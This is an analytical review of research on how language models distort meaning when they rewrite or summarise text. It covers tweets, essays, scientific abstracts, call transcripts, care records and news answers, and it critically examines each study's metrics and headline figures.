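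Some of the reversals come from missed sarcasm. One tweet mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote it as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action. In another case, a post cheered a woman on and included a hashtag equating abortion with murder. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a tribute to her courage, with a pro-choice hashtag.

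Some apparent reversals will be scoring errors. The sample contained only originals that the classifiers had scored correctly, so any rewrite they misclassified would look like a reversal. On feminism, the classifiers were right about 82% of the time. Random errors are unlikely to produce 61% reversals in one direction and 0.4% in the other, but a systematic error could. For example, the classifiers may have tended to score a model's upbeat prose as feminist regardless of its meaning.

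As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to support conservative or liberal views. The biases moved as expected, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instruction became more conservative, so the score responds to political slant. The check doesn't establish that a rewrite with no slant would score zero bias. To establish that, the researchers would need people to read the pairs, which they recommend as a next step.

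The researchers also tested whether a model's slant follows its stated opinions. They had the models complete a statement beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that", scored the answers the same way, and compared them with the biases for five of the nine models. The correlation was r = .41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in bias (r² = 0.17). That figure may be somewhat high, since the same classifiers scored both and could have made the same mistakes on each. The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but pushed people's posts against it. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor predictor of how it will distort someone else's.

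### How small shifts could add up

Apart from the reversals, most of these shifts are small, and Tsirtsis and colleagues wanted to know what they would do across a social network. They describe an edit by a simple formula:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the original opinion, m is the weight the edit gives to it, and ν (nu) is the neutral point, the only score the edit doesn't change. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, every post moves a fifth of the way towards 0.7. A post at 0.3 becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and a post at 0.9 becomes 0.86.

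Now suppose that people's opinions average 0.4. One round of editing raises the average of their posts by 0.06. In the network model, each person repeatedly forms an opinion by averaging the one she started with and the edited posts she reads. The weight on her starting opinion, written λ, is her stubbornness. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as she receives, the population's average opinion eventually shifts by the one-round bias multiplied by

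(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, and the average settles near 0.50. The edits compound because people absorb the edited opinions and then write new posts, which the model edits again.

For a more realistic case, the researchers simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with edits modelled on Gemma's. When 60% of the users let the model edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-round bias. This figure depends on the simulation's assumptions that classifier scores represent beliefs and that these users accept every edit. The researchers did not measure changes in real people's opinions.

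The formula also suggests that the shift could grow when a report is rewritten several times, as when minutes become a briefing and then a newsletter. If a model applied the edit above at each step, a statement at 0.3 would move to 0.38, then 0.44, then 0.50, and a clear opponent would appear undecided. Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test repeated rewriting, and a second rewrite might change less than the first because the text would already be in a model's style.

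### One line in Grok's instructions

The same researchers audited "Explain this post", a feature on X (formerly Twitter) in which the chatbot Grok gives background on a post. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online, along with the instructions X had published for the feature. Grok answered each post five times, with three bullet points each time, making 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

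When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its stance and 4% opposed it. After the researchers adjusted for repeated answers to the same post, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

To find the cause, Wachter and colleagues removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. Only one clearly increased the bias: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is slang for unafraid of disapproval.) It added 20 points to the gap, and without it the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. They attribute the imbalance to the words about challenging mainstream narratives, but the experiment removed the whole line, so "based" could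 also have contributed.

These bullet points add context to a post and don't restate it, so slant in them is a different fault from an unfaithful paraphrase. The posts were also from 2016 and covered a single topic. But the method carries over well to paraphrase. An auditor who finds a directional bias in a summariser can remove its instructions one by one and see whether the bias disappears. This is much easier than finding a cause in the model's training.

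### Essays revised by students and by models

Neither study shows what a person would have done with the same text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students drafted essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

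The models changed the essays far more than the students did. On a measure of how much the mix of words differs between two texts, where 0 means no difference, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude, which distorted the essays least of the models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, whereas the students rarely changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%. Many of the pronouns the models cut were first-person, and the anecdotes that went with them were cut too.

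The models' versions of the essays used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. GPT-4o mini had toned down the offensive sentences, but models asked to improve a text often made it more emphatic. An auditor who checks only for softening will miss the added emphasis.

According to the abstract, models significantly alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. The exact prompts and the size of the shifts in the essays' embeddings, both given in the appendix, make this claim look weaker. The shifts below are for GPT-5 mini without the expert's comments. They have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other.

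| Name of the prompt | What it asked for | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" | 0.051 |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" | 0.240 |
| Expansion | More detail and depth | 0.361 |

The "minimal" prompt asks for a rewrite rather than minimal edits, and the model rewrote the text. The grammar prompt produced a shift about a fifth as large as the "minimal" prompt's. In the runs with the expert's comments, the models were told to revise for grammar but also received advice on claims and evidence. Measured with a second embedding model, GPT-5 mini's shift under the grammar prompt was 0.013 without the comments and 0.042 with them, so some of the change under "grammar only" was probably the model following the advice.

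Even so, individual grammar edits could distort the writer's argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. In its grammar edit, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which the new reason undermines. Claude also dropped the student's "perhaps" and added that the country will be ready once it can introduce the cars efficiently.

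### What distance between embeddings measures

Abdulhai and colleagues interpreted the shifts in embeddings as changes of meaning. They plotted each essay before and after revision and found that the students' essays moved short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved much further, mostly in the same direction.

Claude's edit shows why a short embedding distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning was preserved. The edit reversed the student's reason by changing a handful of words, which would probably move the embedding of a whole essay very little. The students' own revisions also moved the embeddings very little, though many students presumably changed what they argued, since they had just received comments on their claims and evidence. Long distances went with heavy rewording. The similarity scores tested in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* had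 the same weakness.

Embeddings contain information about opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues extracted it by instructing their embedding models to focus on stance, and by comparing each text with typical texts arguing for and against. Abdulhai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of texts differ most, whether the difference is in formality, level of detail or opinion. A shared direction is good evidence that the models made essays more alike, but it doesn't show in what respect.

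A direct test would compare two new versions of one essay, one that is more formal but keeps every claim, and one that changes only "not ready" to "ready". If the formal version is further from the original, distance mostly reflects style. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't run this test. They conclude from examples that the revisions drifted towards support for self-driving cars. The examples are convincing, but judging the stance of all 86 essays before and after revision would show how common the drift was.

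### What the "nearly 70%" counts

They did judge stance in another part of the study, a trial with 100 American writers recruited online. Each wrote an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Of those 55, the researchers classed the 27 who took at least 40% of their text from the model as heavy users. The other 28 took less, or none. GPT-4o then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

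The abstract reports "a nearly 70% increase" in neutral essays. This is a relative increase, meaning that the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. If 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The paper's introduction calls this "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which wrongly suggests that 70% of essays changed sides, when the comparison is between essays by different people. The abstract also describes the scores in AI-written peer reviews as "a full point higher" than in human ones, but the averages in the results section are 4.43 and 4.13.

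The researchers randomised who could use the model, but the people given access chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who could use the model with the 45 who couldn't would avoid this problem. The researchers also didn't ask the writers beforehand what they thought about money, so the trial can't establish that the essays misstated their opinions. The heavy users did say that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who had written alone.

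### Rewriting for the author and reporting to someone else

In the tests with posts and essays, the models were rewriting text for its author. Someone who asks for a more engaging post may welcome a stronger claim, and she can delete it if she doesn't. Measuring how often writers let such changes through takes experiments with people, such as the work of Röttger and colleagues (2026) on AI writing assistance. The prompt that simply asked for a paraphrase of an offensive sentence didn't mention an audience. None of the three studies asked a model to report one person's words to another.

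Reporting what someone said could produce smaller errors or larger ones. A model that writes "she said that ..." isn't putting an insult or an argument in its own voice, so it may have less reason to soften it, and nobody has asked it to make the text more engaging. But the speaker usually doesn't see the report before others read it. The reluctant vicar would notice at once that the model had added a claim about destiny, while the reader of a digest would have no reason to doubt it.

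Researchers could find out by reusing the same tweets. They would ask each model to improve a post and, separately, to tell a stranger what the post's writer thinks, then have people judge the stance of the original and both outputs. Until someone does this, the reversal rates are more useful for choosing which topics to audit first than for estimating how often summaries misrepresent a speaker.

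## Studies that compare summaries with their sources

Other researchers have studied summaries instead of rewrites. They had models summarise scientific papers, customer-service calls, chatbot conversations, opinions on public questions and care records, and then counted what changed between each source and its summary.

### From one trial to patients in general

One medical trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial's conclusion specified two weekly doses and a period of 26 weeks, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

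The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles, and looked for three kinds of change in the claims about results. These examples, in simplified wording, come from their data:

| Change | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
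| From the people studied to a whole category | Among patients having a hip or knee replacement, aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations. |
| From past to present tense | Drinking coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats. |
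| From description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention. | Patients with heart disease should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred option. |

The claim about enoxaparin is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word such as "many" or "75%" to limit it. A text counted as generalised if it made at least one claim of any of the three broader types, and otherwise as restricted. Two coders classified the texts, and a third researcher, who didn't know which ones came from models, classified 100 of them again. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Summaries were judged only against their sources, so a summary that repeated an unjustified generalisation from an abstract counted as faithful.

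Half of the 200 abstracts came from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 88 of those 100 were already generalised, which left the models little room to broaden them. The 100 medical abstracts are more informative, because only 20 were generalised.

| Text | Generalised, plain request | Generalised, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20% | – |
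| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. The 39 is an odds ratio, which compares odds such as 89 to 11 with odds such as 20 to 80. About four and a half times as many summaries as abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. There couldn't have been 39 times as many, because a fifth of the abstracts already contained one.

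The paper recommends Claude for summarising science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. The results for Claude 2 support this recommendation, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the share of generalised texts. Its result (p = 0.064) was almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's (p = 0.047). The paper counts only ChatGPT-4.5's as significantly different from the abstracts, because the two p-values fall on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05. Neither meets the stricter 0.025 that the researchers had set for this analysis. Within each family, including Claude, the newer models generally did worse.

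Most of the changes made the claims broader. With the plain request, Llama 3.3 turned 71 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts into generalised summaries and narrowed only 2 of the 20 generalised ones. Claude 2, tested on all 200 abstracts, broadened 10 and narrowed 13, so it showed no bias in either direction.

The score depends heavily on verb tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so changing "did" to "does" can make a text count as generalised. In the full breakdown that Peters and Chin-Yee give for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that moved from past to present tense in every condition. They suggest that developers could have models summarise studies in the past tense. This would lower the score almost automatically, but "dulaglutide was effective and safe" would still leave out the doses and the 26 weeks.

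Nobody has established why models broaden claims. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that they pick up the habit from scientific writing, where experts often generalise too far. The article also suggests that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound widely applicable. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did, and suggests that this could lead models to overuse generics in summaries. That study didn't repeat the summary test. The newest models in the table date from early 2025, and no replication on models released in 2026 appears to have been published.

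### Experts who summarised the same articles

A writer can condense a long clinical article into a paragraph without broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries.

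Other human writers might do worse than those at *Journal Watch*, who are experts writing for experts. A university press office, for example, may gain attention or funding by making a finding sound bigger. The comparison also left out Claude, whose summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts.

### Calls that become lists of problems

A coder can see a changed tense in a single sentence, but can find other distortions only by comparing the make-up of the whole summary with that of its source. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) makes this comparison for 2,500 real contact-centre calls, each summarised by 20 models. Its method, BlindSpot, covers 15 features of a call, including topics, customer sentiment, the speakers' politeness, the urgency of requests and the order of events.

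GPT-4o first labels every turn in the transcript, a turn being one person's uninterrupted speech. For sentiment, the label might be "negative" or "positive". A program calculates simpler features, such as the length of a turn. A model then splits the summary into single claims, which receive labels in the same way. For each feature, the researchers calculate the difference between the two sets of shares, which they call the fidelity gap:

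gap = ½ × sum of |share in transcript − share in summary|

Suppose a customer starts a call angry and ends it pleased.

| Sentiment | Share of turns in the call | Share of claims in the summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Neutral | 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Positive | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |

The differences add up to 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. A gap of 0 would mean identical proportions, and 1 would mean no overlap. The researchers also calculate the share of the transcript's labels that appear at least once in the summary, which is two out of three here. They call this coverage, but it counts kinds of content, not important points, so "label coverage" is a clearer name.

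All 20 models tended to over-represent negative sentiment and the early part of the call. They under-represented rapport-building and directives (concrete steps one person tells the other to take). A manager who read only the summaries would think the calls were more negative than they were. The average gap across the 15 features was similar for all the models, between 0.258 and 0.289.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report label coverage of 53.7% for entities. The labels are types of entity, such as dates and phone numbers, so a summary that gives one of a call's five dates gets full credit for dates. The figure therefore doesn't support their conclusion that summaries typically omit nearly half of all named entities. The largest gap was for the order of events, at 0.729. They conclude that models frequently change the chronology, but the gap may partly reflect events that the summary left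 out, because one of the labels for this feature is "omitted".

The labels seem fairly reliable. A human annotator checked 1,000 pairs of turns and claims and agreed with GPT-4o on 93.7% of them, though less often on subjective features such as politeness. The calls are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis on the same data.

### Asking for accuracy, and naming what to keep

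When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's share of generalised summaries rose from 46% to 87%. Of the six models tested with both prompts, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Instructions to be faithful had also worked unevenly in the tests with false and improbable sources.

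Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. The length of the summaries could also have contributed. A text counts as generalised if it contains a single broad claim, so a longer summary has more chances to include one, and the analysis didn't adjust for length. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worked better. Setting it to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change it.

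Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a more specific prompt, which warned models against the losses they had found with BlindSpot, and tested it on nine models. Label coverage rose for all nine, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the gap shrank for eight, with an average change of −0.026. Part of the improvement probably came from longer summaries. Most of the nine models wrote more with the new prompt, and across the 20 models, those that compressed more heavily tended to have larger gaps (r = 0.72). But GPT-4.1 improved on both measures while its summaries stayed almost the same length.

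These gains are modest. Choosing prompts by a model judge's score is common, but here it would have favored the old prompt. GPT-4o, judging overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5, rated the new summaries lower for every model, by 0.28 on average.

### Changed meanings and swapped speakers

In BlindSpot, the gap for speakers was among the smallest, at 0.148, with label coverage of 98%. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this as a sign that models attribute statements reliably, but the measure can't establish that. There are only two speaker labels, agent and customer, so a summary that represents each of them once has full label coverage. If a summary attributed one of the agent's promises to the customer and one of the customer's promises to the agent, each speaker's share would stay the same.

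DIAL-SUMMER is better suited to finding such mistakes, because human annotators checked each summary for ten specific types of error. In this study, Ramnath and colleagues found lost attribution in about a fifth of 192 summaries of chatbot conversations. They divide the errors into two levels, one for the order and speakers of the turns and one for their content.

| Level | Error | What the annotators looked for |
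|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | The turns appear in the wrong order. |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | The summary doesn't mention a turn at all. |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | The summary swaps or confuses the speakers. |
| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | The summary assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar. |
| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said appears as a fact. |
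| Within a turn | Wrong linking | The details are real, but the summary connects the wrong ones. |
| Within a turn | Changed meaning | A different word or phrase alters what the speaker said. |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic conversation | The summary reports a remark that nobody made. |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic context | The summary adds an explanation from outside the conversation. |
| Within a turn | Missed conversation | Any detail is missing. |

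Ramnath and colleagues illustrate two kinds of summary error with a conversation in which a person asks an assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe and says that the result sounds "very yummy". Their example of misattribution is a summary in which the assistant found it yummy, and their example of changed meaning is one in which the person asked for steak and tofu. The changed-meaning category also includes exaggerations, questions reported as statements and misunderstood idioms, so a count of changed meanings doesn't show how many made a speaker sound more forceful.

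Ramnath and colleagues class every error as a hallucination except viewpoint distortion and the two kinds of omission. Hallucinations therefore include changed meaning and misattribution, and most kinds occurred in roughly 15% to 30% of the summaries. Of the summaries, 62% had at least one hallucination within a turn and 24% had at least one at the dialogue level. Misattribution is a dialogue-level hallucination, so it can't have affected more than 24%. Missed turns occurred in 29.7% of the summaries and missed details in 73.4%. No summary made an assumption about a speaker's identity, perhaps because the speakers were named only "Human" and "Assistant".

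Llama 3.3 70B generated all the summaries, and each conversation had only two speakers and at most 20 turns. A summariser has many more chances to confuse speakers in a meeting where eight people talk over one another. The researchers attribute some of the errors to the change of narrator. Speakers call themselves "I" and each other "you", and the summariser has to replace each pronoun with the right person.

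Changed meaning was also the hardest error for model judges to detect. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 52%, where guessing would give 50%. For misattribution, they scored 71% and 73%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept changes that the annotators, who applied a moderately strict standard, marked as errors. If so, some of the changes may have been too small for most readers to mind.

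### Minority opinions in public deliberation

A public consultation can produce hundreds of comments, and an official who reads only the summary depends on it to know which objections people raised. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise public opinion. The researchers posed ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and collected 300 written opinions on each from people in the United States. They gave the models sets of these opinions to summarise, then scored each summary on representativeness, meaning how well it captured individual opinions from the set. Minority opinions scored lower for every model.

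The scores came from DeliberationJudge, a small language model that the researchers trained on human ratings. To collect the ratings, they recruited another 4,500 people, who each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary. DeliberationJudge's scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model.

The human ratings have a weakness for this purpose, because the raters hadn't contributed to the opinions the models summarised. A rater with a rare view could give a faithful summary a low mark because nobody in the source shared that view. A judge trained on such ratings may have learned to give rare opinions low scores even when the summary includes them. The finding that all 18 models under-represent minorities is plausible, but some of the difference could come from the judge.

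The scores also don't show how much space a summary should give a minority. Suppose 300 residents comment on a plan to close a street to cars, and 12 of them are disabled people who would lose access to their homes. Their proportional share of a 200-word summary is eight words, barely enough to mention the objection. That may be enough for a council that wants to know which option is popular, but a council looking for harms it ought to prevent needs a fuller account of those 12 comments than of the 50 complaints that the street is noisy.

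Comparing a model's summary with a human one may not reveal missing perspectives. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on Reddit, cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which both the models' summaries and the reference summaries under-represented some perspectives. The audit traces losses at stages from the choice of communities, posts and comments to the final rewriting. A summariser can't report a minority view that an earlier step removed, and an auditor who compares the summary only with the text the model received won't notice the loss.

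### The same care record with the gender changed

An auditor who compares a model's summaries of two versions of the same source doesn't have to decide how much space each point deserves. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, with a male and a female version of each person's records. The study compared the summaries' sentiment, vocabulary and themes.

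Google's Gemma produced the largest differences. Its summaries of the male versions focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language, while its summaries of the female versions more often played down the person's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. Both models date from 2024.

Because the paired records described the same needs, different health problems among men and women can't explain a consistent difference between their summaries. A social worker who had only one of the summaries couldn't notice the difference. If a woman's summary describes her as managing with some help, it may look reasonable on its own, even if the same notes about a man produced a list of his disabilities. The comparison can't detect a model that plays down everyone's needs equally, so summaries also need to be checked against the original records.

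### Faults that recur across domains

The most consistent fault across these studies is that summaries omit the limits on a claim. Summaries of scientific papers turned results about certain patients into results about patients in general, and summaries of chatbot conversations stated users' claims as fact. Both kinds of summary drop the link between a claim and the people or evidence behind it, which makes the claim sound more certain.

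Several studies also found that a passage's position in the source affects whether it reaches the summary. Summaries gave too much weight to the early segments of the calls and, in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), to the beginnings of product reviews and interviews. Ramnath and colleagues found that the summariser most often missed turns in the middle. For parliamentary debates, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* warns that models may under-represent speakers because of when they speak, regardless of what they say. The effect can be small, as in BlindSpot, where the gap for position was one of the lowest, at 0.161.

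Summaries shift tone in different directions. The contact-centre summaries exaggerated the negative side of calls, whereas Gemma's played down women's needs. A model's good result on one fault is also weak evidence that it avoids another. Llama 3 treated men's and women's records alike, but a later model from the same family broadened more scientific claims than any other model Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

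### When an omission misleads

On average, the contact-centre transcripts were about 24 times as long as their summaries, so the summaries had to leave out most of what people said. A gap of 0 wouldn't be desirable, because a summary would have to give greetings and small talk the same share of space as they had in the call. The 73.4% of chatbot summaries with a missing detail are similarly hard to interpret, because even leaving the potato salad out of a recipe's description counted as a missing detail. Ramnath and colleagues call this standard extremely harsh and say that what a summary needs to include depends on its user.

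Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker is an error for every reader, but an omission, such as leaving out the councillor's condition, misleads only readers who need the missing information. If a customer hesitates several times before agreeing to a new contract, the employee who handles the next call needs to know only that the customer agreed, but a manager checking whether the first employee explained the contract clearly also needs to know about the hesitation. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues list such uses for each of their 15 features, but they didn't test whether any of the omissions led to a worse decision.

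## Misreported speech in products and in print

Researchers had the models write those summaries as a test, so no reader had relied on them. The evidence on paraphrases that reach the public consists of a large study of chatbots answering questions about the news and scattered cases in which someone noticed that a published report misstated what a speaker had said.

### Four assistants and 2,709 answers

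The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the large study with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The broadcasters asked them in 14 languages, used the free version of each assistant, and began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both now well out of date.

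At the broadcasters, 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They called a fault significant if it made a material difference, which for accuracy meant it could materially mislead a reader.

| Criterion | What the journalists asked | Answers with a significant fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy | Are the facts right, and do direct quotations match their source? | 20% |
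| Context | Does a non-expert get enough to understand the answer? | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Is it clear what is opinion, and whose? | 6% |
| Editorialising | Does the answer add a value judgement and credit it to the broadcaster? | 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's reporting |

Some answers failed on several criteria, and 45% failed on at least one. Counting minor faults as well raises the figure to 81%.

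### "Misrepresented 45% of the time"

The meaning of the 45% figure soon changed. According to the headline of Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), AI misrepresents news content 45% of the time, and beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* uses almost the same wording.

This isn't a fair paraphrase. An answer misrepresents news content only if it misreports something a news organisation published, and many of the 45% had a different fault. The largest group had faulty sourcing, which included giving no link to a specific page, even if every word of the answer was true. Leaving out the link makes an answer harder to check but doesn't misrepresent anyone's reporting. Gemini left it out in 42% of its answers. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini answered and added that such a widely known fact didn't need a link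 to NOS.

The main accuracy question was also about factuality, not faithfulness. In late May 2025, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. Gemini's answer cited no article, so it could not have misreported one. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and its source was a BBC article from 2006. Copilot may have reported the article accurately, but the information was nearly twenty years out of date.

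The study does measure roughly what the headline describes. Among the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's reporting, 15% significantly misreported it, either in the facts or in a direct quotation. This figure probably understates the problem a little, because it omits some false attributions that a broadcaster could reasonably object to. For example, Gemini told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires. None of the answer's five links led to CBC, whose journalists could find such statements only in interviews with experts. Unlinked attributions such as "according to GPB" also appeared in 15% of answers, mostly Gemini's. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added.

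The EBU's own page for the study says that AI "routinely misrepresents news content", and 15% is arguably enough to justify "routinely". A fair summary of the larger figure is that journalists found a serious fault in 45% of the answers, most often in the sourcing. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) comes close, saying that 45% of answers had significant issues and giving the shares for sourcing and accuracy separately.

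### How far the 45% depends on the test

Gemini had a significant fault in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Sourcing accounts for most of the difference. On the general accuracy question, Gemini had the fewest answers with significant errors, 94 against 111 to 135 for the others, but it did worst on direct quotations.

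Part of Gemini's sourcing problem may come from the request to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. The EBU suggests that Gemini followed this request only superficially, naming the broadcaster without linking to its articles. Someone who asked the same question without that request might not get those false attributions. The assistants also had access to more material than usual, because many of the broadcasters normally try to block them from their sites and lifted the blocks while collecting answers.

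Newsrooms' ratings of answers to the same 30 questions varied widely. The share with a significant fault ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy from 8% to 40%. Each newsroom rated only about 120 answers, so chance could move its overall figure by around nine points in either direction, which isn't enough to explain the range. The assistants may be worse in some languages. The EBU also thinks newsrooms probably applied the scale differently, despite shared training materials and examples. Project teams rechecked every fault that a journalist had marked significant, but the report doesn't describe a similar check of the answers that passed, so the process was better at removing false alarms than at finding faults the journalists had missed.

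### What happened to people's words

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant faults in those quotations. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. Some quotations seem to have been invented, such as a description of Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" that doesn't appear in the cited source. Others were paraphrases inside quotation marks.

The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The article Perplexity cited quoted Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the union Unite, saying that the union's members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000" without "mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000" without any compensation. Perplexity's version keeps the sum and the complaint, but it replaces "savage",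 which condemns whoever is making the cuts, with "drastic", which mostly describes their size. It also reads like a press release, and it narrows "mitigation", which could have meant other kinds of help, to compensation.

Another of Perplexity's altered quotations changed the meaning of a European Parliament statement about Türkiye. The Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet". This turned a refusal to negotiate the criteria into a judgment that Türkiye had not met them.

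One of the errors may have started with reporters. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only the adjective and adding "trade war" themselves. Radio-Canada's journalist thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the phrase from those reports.

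The assistants also moved opinions from one speaker to another, or removed the speaker altogether:

- ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The speaker was his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, and the cited article said so.
- Copilot told Czech Radio, as a fact, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra.
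- Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, which SVT called "deeply troubling" because it had not criticised him.
- Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk and a Nazi salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not made one.

The last of these reports a statement that nobody made, and a search for invented quotations would miss it because it contains no quotation.

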